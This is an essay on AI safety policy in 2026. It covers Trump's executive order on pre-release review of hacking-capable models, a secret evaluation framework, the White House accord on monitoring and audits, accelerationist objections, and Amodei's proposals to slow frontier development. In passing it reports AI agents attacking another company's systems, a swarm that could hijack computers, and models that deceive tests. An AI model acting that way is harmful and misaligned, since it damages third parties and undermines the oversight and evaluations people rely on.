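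Trump was due to sign an order on AI security on May 21, but cancelled the signing at short notice. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and everybody else, and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". On June 2 he signed a revised version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

Under the order, officials develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations running critical infrastructure can prepare. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals,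 community banks and local utilities get AI tools to defend themselves, and sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs.

Under the order's text, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the public might wait some weeks longer. News reports generally described the period instead as a review before public release.

This policy puts the defence-building claim into practice and closely resembles what Anthropic had just done with Mythos Preview. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* added the rivalry claim, promising that the "best and safest tech" would reach users rapidly and that America would continue to dominate.

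The order sets deadlines only for government agencies and doesn't require AI companies to do anything. One clause rules out reading its section on frontier models as authority for compulsory licensing or approval. The order also defines the models it covers only by their hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at breaking into computers would fall outside the definition.

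The most visible change between May and June was the length of the review. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that the May draft allowed the government up to 90 days and that some in the industry had wanted 14. The only other notable difference BGR found is that the June version adds the commerce secretary to the officials to consult.

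David Sacks, who still advised Trump from outside the White House, seems to have played a large part in this. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that he and Ryan Baasch, an economic official, pushed for the clause against licensing. It also credits Sacks with securing the 30-day limit and keeping the framework voluntary when others wanted it compulsory. The account relies on an unnamed source, who may have wanted to flatter him. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) calls the signed text nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on May 22. If so, Sacks either won most of these points before the draft leaked or stopped others from reversing them, and cancelling the ceremony changed little except the 90 days.

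A 90-day review before release probably would not have ended America's lead over China. It would have delayed sales of a finished model, but the company could have gone on training the next one. Companies also spend weeks on their own tests before a launch, and the government could do its review at the same time. The delay would have cost companies revenue, which pays for research, and that is a better objection than Trump's, which was about China. The rivalry argument evidently worked better with him for people who wanted less review than for those who wanted more.

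### A rulebook the public can't read

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On August 3, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the framework was finished. A day later, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it and would share the details only with selected companies.

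There are sensible reasons to keep details of the tests secret. A company that knew the exact questions could train its model to fail them, and a detailed test of hacking skill might teach people to hack. Neither reason obviously justifies secrecy about who decides, how a company can appeal, or how the government picks the partners that get early access. In June, Victoria Espinel, who heads a software industry group, had praised the order for starting a "structured and transparent process".

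Secrecy also defeats the claim that testing encourages adoption, because in Carpenter and colleagues' model, approval creates confidence only if people can easily see the test results. A hospital manager who doesn't know what the government tested, or whether a particular AI model passed, has no new reason to trust it. The framework could still protect the hospital by getting flaws fixed before criminals find them.

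Opponents of the secrecy also used the language of innovation. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), thanked Trump on September 9 for advancing AI in an "innovative and safe manner". The signatories described themselves as advocates of policy that strengthens American innovation and asked him to publish the framework. Trahan made the more traditional argument that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). By August she was also co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill to create such oversight.

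Neither approach had worked by October 6, when *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators were asking how much the industry had influenced the unpublished text. The letter had had only four weeks to change the president's mind, so its failure is weak evidence about the merits of its wording.

### The September accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI.

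*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the six companies promised. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. A separate internal team will check that this monitoring works, and so will an independent outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members will receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they reveal.

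This is more precise than the promises Biden got from four of the same companies in July 2023, which didn't settle who would do the auditing. But the companies still have no regulator to answer to, so a board can release a model even if an auditor finds that it is dangerous. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) also points out that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to.

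Trump called the accord "morally binding". It might also have a little legal force, because a company that publicly promises an audit and then skips it could face a complaint that it deceived its customers or investors. The text also leaves open turning the steps into law later. Amodei, who wants tests that could block a model's release, called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

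At the same meeting Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave the reasoning behind it: "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned." Kelly used the same argument in 2024 to explain why the country needed a government institute, while Huang used it at a ceremony for self-regulation. The adoption claim is consistent with both uses because it does not specify who should check that AI is safe.

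On the day he signed the accord, Trump also promised that he would "never stifle" the technology, though he did set up a task force to watch the industry. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported on October 16 that the task force had begun work, told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". This language was firmer than Trump's, but an instruction from a task force is weaker than a statute with fines, such as California's.

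### Persuasion or events?

Safety advocates could take some credit for the change in federal policy. They had argued since 2023 that the government should test powerful models before release, and in 2026 President Trump, who had revoked Biden's rules, asked for such testing.

The timing suggests that events mattered more than arguments. Every argument for testing in 2026 was available in January 2025, when Trump rejected it. Since then, a model had appeared that could find serious flaws in software the government itself uses. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the June order a "course correction" that could not undo the years Trump had wasted.

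No comparable new event occurred between May 21 and June 2, so the cut in the review period from 90 days to 30 is the clearest example of persuasion in the record. Technology executives and advisers who wanted a shorter review did the persuading.

Arguments probably did help shape how officials interpreted Mythos Preview. A few months earlier, Washington had hardly reacted to the Mexican data thefts, which did real harm. Mythos Preview had harmed nobody, but Anthropic's explanation for withholding it gave officials a reason to worry, and giving defenders a head start was a policy they could copy. Earlier persuasion also meant that CAISI already existed and knew how to test models. If Trump had abolished it instead of renaming it, the government would have had far less expertise when it suddenly wanted tests.

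The September accord is harder to explain. It came after a summer of incidents, and its wording on hacking is plainly a response to them. But Rugaber and colleagues report that the meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI, and Trump used it to announce that the companies would also do more for people living near data centres. Opposition to data centres was growing in both parties, and elections were five weeks away. He may therefore have acted on something like the backlash claim, offering reassurance before voters demanded laws, without being convinced that AI was dangerous.

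### Does the message work on voters?

Advocates who say that safety helps innovation presumably think this argument persuades people better than talk of danger does. There is little evidence either way, and published experiments comparing it with other appeals seem to be very rare or nonexistent.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, comes closest to testing whether the progress argument wins public support. In three experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and false information. This is evidence against critics' claim that talk of extinction crowds out other concerns.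 None of the headlines presented safety as a way to get AI's benefits sooner, so the experiments can't show whether that argument would have won more support for a law.

In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked more than 3,000 Americans whether they would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security or develop AI as fast as possible. About 80% wanted the rules even if AI developed more slowly as a result. People can say this to a pollster without giving anything up. But if most voters already accept the trade-off, telling them that it doesn't exist will win few new supporters for safety rules and might make the danger sound less serious.

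A proper test would give randomly chosen groups different arguments for the same bill and ask whether they supported it. If about half of people support the bill to begin with, reliably detecting a five-point difference between two arguments takes roughly 1,600 people in each group, which any large advocacy organisation could afford.

Voters may be the wrong audience to study, though, because advocates seem to have designed the argument for officials who fear losing to China or being blamed for lost growth. Officials are much harder to study. Even an experiment that split all 535 members of Congress into two groups could reliably detect only differences of about 12 percentage points or more.

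## Why do accelerationists reject the claim that safety enables progress?

Safety advocates aim their case at people who want growth, but accelerationists, who want growth most, have generally rejected the argument. They object to delay, regulators, and the companies that ask for regulation, though few of them object to safe products.

### A cure that arrives a year late

Andreessen claims that any slowdown in AI leads to deaths. Suppose, for example, that AI will discover a cure that saves a million people a year, and a safety rule delays it by a year. A million people who would have lived then die. Nobody can identify the patients the cure would have saved, so politicians don't have to answer to their families.

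Now suppose the extra year also makes an AI catastrophe less likely. The delay saves lives on average if

(fall in the chance of catastrophe) × (deaths in the catastrophe) > deaths caused by the delay.

The table shows how much the year must lower that chance to break even. The second row uses the 170,000 deaths a day from all causes that Bostrom cites, or about 62 million a year.

| What AI would prevent | If the catastrophe would kill 10 million | If it would kill all 8 billion people |
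|---|---|---|
| One disease (1 million deaths a year) | 10 percentage points | 0.0125 points (1 in 8,000) |
| Every death (62 million a year) | Never worth the delay | 0.78 points (about 1 in 130) |

So a very small chance of extinction can outweigh a cure, but the risk of a disaster on the scale of a bad pandemic often can't. The table assumes that the extra year reduces the risk. A year of paperwork that left the risk unchanged would lead to a million deaths with no benefit.

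Bostrom's case for haste starts from a simple model. He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or whenever *x* is below about 97%. But this compares launching now with never launching, and most safety advocates want to wait, not to give up AI for good. It also depends on the 1,400 years. If medicine added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would fall to 33%.

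When Bostrom allows for waiting, launching at once is still best in most cases if the risk is low, while a higher risk usually justifies a delay of a few years. Even these results probably overstate the harm of a short delay. His main models assume that one person in 40 dies each year until superintelligence arrives, which matches an average of 40 remaining years of life, but at 170,000 deaths a day the true figure is about one in 130. A year's wait therefore means about three times as many deaths in the models as in reality. Bostrom also told a critic that he would not argue that it is correct to count only people now alive.

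But waiting also has dangers. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligence could protect humanity from other threats, such as engineered diseases. Delay therefore reduces total risk only if the risk from AI is large enough compared with the risks it would protect against.

Delaying AI also doesn't necessarily delay a cure by the same amount. If a rule holds back next year's model, researchers can still use this year's, and a new drug still has to go through clinical trials. Accelerationists can fairly answer that better models would find more cures, but the loss from a year's delay would still be only a fraction of a year's deaths.

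### If safety sells, why require it?

The adoption and capability claims are hard to use as an argument for safety laws, because companies will supply safety without a law if it is profitable. If it isn't profitable, a law will cost them money, and safety advocates should stop saying that safety helps business.

In September 2026, David Sacks responded to Anthropic and OpenAI's calls for a slower pace by saying they were free to slow down. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that product liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies. He told the two companies to stop asking for an approval process and for an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel". In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

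Dario Amodei supplies some evidence for Sacks's side. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice won them over. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls such pressures "market-like forces" and thinks people underestimate them. But a company whose recruits don't care about safety would face little of this pressure. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Lockwood quotes on his website, Amodei concludes that commercial rivalry will make it increasingly hard to focus on the risk of AI acting against its makers' wishes, and that only legislation can solve this.

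Safety can benefit society without being profitable for the company, which resolves the dilemma. Sacks's appeal to liability partly addresses this mismatch, because a company that must compensate strangers has a reason to protect them. From December 9, 2026, the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so injured people won't have to prove the maker was careless.

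Liability works less well for very large disasters, because a company can't pay more than it is worth, and no one could sue after an extinction. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May 2026. If one of its models had a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm would be $100 billion, but the company's expected loss would be at most $9.65 billion. Liability would therefore give it less than a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent the disaster.

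Sacks's advice to slow down voluntarily has another weakness. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, and companies that agree to slow down together risk looking like the cartel he warns against.

### What regulators can't know

Adam Thierer has spent more than three decades arguing for what he calls permissionless innovation, the freedom to create new things without prior approval. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which he calls the "mother, may I" approach.

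The think tank ITIF defines the precautionary principle as the view that governments should limit the use of a technology until its proponents prove it safe. ITIF prefers an "innovation principle", under which governments assume that most new technologies do more good than harm and build guardrails only where necessary. Its report *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists lower quality and slower adoption among the harms of precaution, the reverse of what safety advocates predict.

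The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the most fundamental version of this objection in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, which Reason quotes. He argued that people learn what is dangerous by trying things, so demanding proof of safety beforehand amounts to "trial without error". Such a demand also leaves existing dangers in place, because people reduce them with new technology. Self-driving cars, for example, can't prevent crashes if they never reach the road. On this view, safety advocates have the relationship backwards, because progress makes people safer.

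The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), a conservative commentary, uses Amodei's own statements to argue against his call for regulation. It cites his writing that more intelligent models are better at deceiving tests and that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside them, and argues that the government almost certainly understands no more. Winter and Bullock, lawyers who take the risks seriously, concede part of this in *Radical Optionality*. They expect AI to be unusually difficult to regulate, and note that forecasters underestimated the growth of solar power for more than a decade.

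But not knowing which products are dangerous isn't always a reason to allow them. Suppose 99 of 100 new AI products would each bring $1 billion of benefit, one would cause a disaster, and a regulator can't tell which. Allowing all of them is better than banning all of them only if the disaster would cost less than $99 billion. The innovation principle is plainly right for most consumer products, but it may be wrong for a product that could help start a pandemic.

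Wildavsky's argument also requires that people survive their errors, as Bostrom points out in his work on existential risk. The objection applies much more strongly to some rules than to others. A regulator needs a lot of knowledge to decide whether a model is safe, but very little to require a company to report that its agents broke into someone else's computers. These reports also give regulators the knowledge they lack.

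In 2019, ITIF recommended targeted solutions for specific problems "if they occur". An AI agent attacking another company was then a hypothetical worst case. It happened in the summer of 2026, so a rule on at least that problem is now consistent with ITIF's advice.

### Rules that outlive their reasons

Even a sensible rule may stay in force after it has stopped being useful. In the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), Thierer argues that regulators who imagine the worst add "layer upon layer of mandates" until they block progress. Each rule may seem a small burden by itself, but if legislators add ten rules a year and repeal 2% of those in force, the total climbs towards 500, where repeals match additions.

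The American ban on supersonic flight over land lasted 52 years, which supports Thierer's argument. AI rules have so far been less durable. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI less than 15 months after it was issued, and the European Commission proposed delaying some of the AI Act's rules before they had taken effect. But laws are harder to undo than executive orders, because repeal takes a legislative majority rather than a president's signature, and by then an agency and many consultants may depend on the law.

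The best reply is to give each rule an expiry date. If all rules lapsed after five years, adding the same ten a year would never leave more than 50 in force unless legislators voted to renew some. The drawback is that opponents could end a useful rule just by blocking its renewal.

A draft by the American lawmakers Obernolte and Trahan would override state AI laws for three years, after which the state rules could return (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). This expiry date would not please accelerationists, because it would let states regulate AI again.

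### Who gains from the rules?

Sacks has also accused Anthropic of wanting regulation for its own benefit. In October 2025 he wrote that it was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*), meaning that it was frightening the government into passing rules that only large companies can easily follow. He blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, and its co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

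He repeated the charge when Amodei published a plan for legislation in November 2026. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that the plan would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

Sacks is right that fixed costs weigh most on companies with few customers, but Amodei replies that the laws he supports exempt small companies. In an August 2026 post archived by The Code, he says that SB 53 exempts companies below $500 million and that Anthropic tries to slow the leading companies while helping smaller ones. The FRONTIER Act in Congress would also base duties on developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Lawfare reports that startups disagree that such exemptions spare them.

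Sacks has a better case about the threshold that decides which models a bill covers. In October 2026 he criticised a bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill treated any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). That is a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover more and more companies that are nowhere near the frontier. Lawmakers could fix this by exempting companies with low revenue or by raising the threshold regularly, and a company that resisted both changes would deserve Sacks's suspicion.

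Anthropic would also lose money under a law that slowed frontier AI development. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August. Three months at the lower rate bring in $4.5 billion less than at the higher one, so a law that delayed its growth by three months could cost the company billions. This estimate is probably too high, since some of the growth came from models already on sale. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, but he has an interest in saying so.

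Whether Anthropic would gain overall depends on whom the law slowed. Anthropic would keep its place near the front if the law slowed every developer equally, but it would lose some of its lead if the law slowed only the best models and let others catch up, as Amodei says he prefers. The text of a bill is therefore better evidence of capture than the motives of its supporters. Sacks has interests too. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence, describes him in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) as a venture capitalist with extensive investments in AI.

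### Which disputes could evidence settle?

The charge of capture can largely be tested with evidence. Researchers could count how many AI companies near the $500 million threshold merge, move or stop growing after a law takes effect, and compare them with similar companies elsewhere. They could also track how many AI rules legislators repeal over the next decade, and whether companies keep paying for safety measures such as OpenAI's monitoring once people have forgotten the incidents of 2026.

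An accelerationist and a safety advocate can agree on how many people a cure would save but disagree about delaying it for a year of safety work, because the accelerationist thinks that year would reduce the chance of human extinction by one in 100,000 and the advocate thinks one in 100. There is no record of past human extinctions to show which estimate is right. Evidence can partly settle the argument about what regulators can know, since researchers can check how many incidents pre-release tests predicted. But who should bear the burden of proof depends on how bad the worst case is and how likely it seems.

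### Safety of another kind, at another time

Many optimists about technology hold a milder view than Andreessen or Sacks. When Jason Crawford wrote that many supporters of progress see safety as the enemy, a reader replied on his Roots of Progress newsletter that even strong supporters of AI don't see it that way. The reader wrote that they object to too much safety too soon and to the wrong kind, such as the rules Europe was then drafting. The reader also argued that language models had almost no control over anything, so people could improve the safeguards as the technology developed.

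Crawford partly conceded the point, saying he should perhaps have written that many see *concern* about safety as the enemy. He wanted the kind of safety that engineering provides. He wrote that nuclear engineers did very good work and that containment structures helped to prevent casualties at Three Mile Island. He thought the mistake was to make reactors wait for approval from a regulator that had no incentive to weigh costs against benefits.

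Crawford's distinction gives both sides something to negotiate about. A safety advocate could accept a regulator that had to publish the losses it expected from each delay alongside the harm it expected to prevent, and an accelerationist who shared the reader's view would have little reason to oppose better test environments. The reader's point about timing is less persuasive now that companies let AI agents run software and use the internet. On the reader's own reasoning, the time for stronger safeguards is closer, if it has not already arrived.

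## Do these arguments concede too much to accelerationists?

Some people who want more caution also reject the case that safety serves progress. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, wants an international agreement to halt work on superintelligence, and the campaign groups PauseAI and ControlAI want something similar. These groups want AI development to slow down, so a promise that safety won't slow anyone down doesn't help them. Critics of corporate power, such as the AI Now Institute and Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, worry more about companies deciding how much safety is affordable.

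### When safety costs more than it earns

Suppose a safety measure costs an AI company $1 billion and removes a 1% chance of a $500 billion disaster. The company would bear $20 billion of the damage, through lawsuits and lost sales, and other people would bear the rest. The measure is worth $5 billion to society (1% of $500 billion) but only $0.2 billion to the company. If the company pays for it, society gains $4 billion overall and the company loses $0.8 billion.

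More generally, suppose a measure lowers the probability of a disaster by *p*, and the disaster would cost society *D*, of which the company would bear *F*. A company that cares only about money will pay for the measure if it costs less than *pF*, while society should want it if it costs less than *pD*. In the example, the company would therefore reject measures costing between $0.2 billion and $5 billion that society should want. It would pay for the measure in the example only if it had to bear $100 billion of the damage, or if the measure brought in another $0.8 billion of profit.

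A safety measure that makes society richer but is bad for business still serves progress. But an official who supports safety because it is good for business has a reason to oppose that measure, and measures like it are the ones that need a law, because companies have little reason to adopt them voluntarily.

Karpf (2026) argues in the newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Dario Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned. Karpf's evidence is that Amodei is very concerned about AI but not concerned enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. The claim is too strong, since Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest are aligned on any measure that costs less than *pF*.

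Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, drew up a longer list of charges, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. One is that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop if it cannot show that the risks are under control, whatever its rivals do. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility and listed choices that cost Anthropic money, including strict biological safeguards, the delayed release of Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, accepts that these choices were expensive but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. So companies do sometimes sacrifice profit for safety, but outsiders can't rely on them to do so.

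### Four other charges

An advocate who recommends testing because it speeds up adoption implicitly agrees to judge safety by its effect on progress, so slower adoption would count against testing. Even when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, he gave assurance that developers could do it "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If Chinese companies caught up during the slowdown, his opponents could quote that sentence as a reason to end it.

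Critics also complain that talk of benefits draws attention away from catastrophic risks. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the most frustrating thing about Amodei's essays is that he feels obliged to open with AI's great potential. It also says he asserts, without arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint about attention fits the later AI summits better than it fits Amodei, who turns to loss of control and bioterrorism in his second paragraph.

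A third charge is that the argument makes it respectable for AI companies to race. Amodei's strategy for Anthropic is a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that careful practices are possible and its rivals copy them. He admits that this works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that rivals will join both races. After the White House accord in September, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". This was one of three items on Calvin's list that Amodei agreed the company could have handled better. The same vocabulary also makes it easier for companies to engage in safetywashing.

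The last charge, that advocates say things they don't believe, is hard to prove against any particular person, and it doesn't seem true of Amodei. He writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Karpf, who is no admirer, thinks Amodei believes what he says. The charge would be more serious against someone who privately expected human extinction but talked in public only about consumer trust. Officials who found out would have reason to doubt that person on both subjects.

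### Why make the argument anyway?

Defenders of these arguments can say that they bring in people who would never join a campaign for a halt. The best example is *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies. The signatories begin by saying that AI "could help create a dramatically better future", then warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results. They write that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and few people in such jobs would have signed a demand to stop their own work.

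The letter's request was also modest. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development, so that the option would exist if needed. They did not ask anyone to slow down. Someone who thinks a halt is urgent and someone who thinks it will never be necessary could both sign the letter.

Whether a modest request is wise depends on how it affects the chances of a bigger one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a campaign for a halt has a 10% chance of success and a halt would cut the risk of catastrophe by 8 percentage points. The campaign would then reduce the risk by 0.8 points on average. A campaign for a modest law that has a 60% chance of success and would cut the risk by 1 point reduces it by 0.6 points on average. The modest campaign is better only if it leaves more than a 2.5% chance of a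 halt later, because 2.5% of 8 points is 0.2, the difference between the two campaigns. Supporters of small steps think a first law makes the next one easier to pass. Critics think people who have heard for years that safety requires no sacrifices will refuse to make any for it.

People who want a global pause disagree about tactics too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, describes a dispute over whether to focus on demanding that companies "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes making a unilateral stop the main or only demand. Mowshowitz thinks anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

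In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving describes a unilateral pause that a company might accept. The company stops capabilities research, defines the pause in its own terms, and moves its staff to alignment and products. If nobody else pauses, it starts training again. This would cost much less than closing down, because the company could keep selling and improving products based on its existing models. Irving also doubts that a promise to pause *if others do* is always easier to get, since the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals.

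### Amodei asks the industry to slow down

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* went beyond transparency laws to propose binding tests. Three months later, he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026).

Amodei opens the essay by writing that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. He then says that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building its successors. He thinks this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The other reason is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He fears that in 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

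He proposed three steps:

- every leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others did;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress;
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

A company can take only the first step on its own, and Karpf thinks that step would achieve little. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it and the penalties are severe. He expects evaluators without that backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at the energy company Enron. He also points to pay, having seen Anthropic advertise entry-level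 jobs at around $400,000 a year. He expects that an evaluator who earns a fifth of that for similar work at the next desk will eventually apply for one of those jobs.

This is a good argument for making the evaluators compulsory, and Amodei does ask governments to require them of other companies. It is a weaker argument against starting without a law, because even an evaluator who hopes for a job at Anthropic might notice something its employees had missed.

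Other company leaders responded within hours. *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators too, and that Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right."

### Is a slowdown a cartel?

Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of agreeing to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, making subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is the public exchange of September 12, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's proposals.

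*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs would accept each company deciding for itself to slow down, and object only to an agreement among rivals. They also cite the employees' letter, which refers to competitive pressure, as a sign that coordination began in the summer. But that pressure is why a company won't slow down on its own.

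The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. Altman's promise to admit evaluators and Musk's three words are weak evidence of a deal to hold back progress. If the plaintiffs do prove one, the companies may not be able to defend it by saying that it made AI safer. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a society of engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against one another on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public.

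Amodei had foreseen the problem and in his essay asked the government to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. Donald Trump rejected the calls for regulation. If the suit succeeds, only the government will be able to arrange a joint slowdown.

### The bill and the sequel

In October someone leaked a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted and shared with a few congressional offices. *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company, known for promoting safety, as now on the defensive. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Calvin objected that it would override important parts of state law and set an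 enormously high bar for the federal government to block a model.

The bill also left out Amodei's proposals for slowing down. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that Congress treats a draft as a statement of what the sender wants. The best evidence for the critics' charge is that, a month after Anthropic's chief executive said publicly that AI must slow down, the text his company had given legislators proposed less. The bill didn't win over accelerationists either, since David Sacks attacked what was apparently the same bill for covering too many companies.

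Anthropic said it would revise the bill, and Amodei's next essay, on November 30, was closer to what the advocates wanted. He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He wrote that federal rules should mainly be a floor that states could exceed, and that obeying them should not protect a company from lawsuits. Keeping liability raises *F*, the share of a disaster that the company bears, and the other rules would cover much of what liability misses. Amodei had opposed an earlier attempt to override state laws in 2025, so the angry response to the leak may have mostly reminded him of a position he already held.

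According to the sequel, Anthropic will also wait at least 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. After reading the sequel, he changed the slower speed to 85 (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

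Simple arithmetic supports him. If, as he assumes, six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Research would continue during each wait with the previous model, so if every new model doubles the pace of research, the waits would delay progress by only about 42 days. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a first small step, and suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days for a law. On the same assumptions, that would delay progress by six to nine months. In September he had hoped for "an extra year or two".

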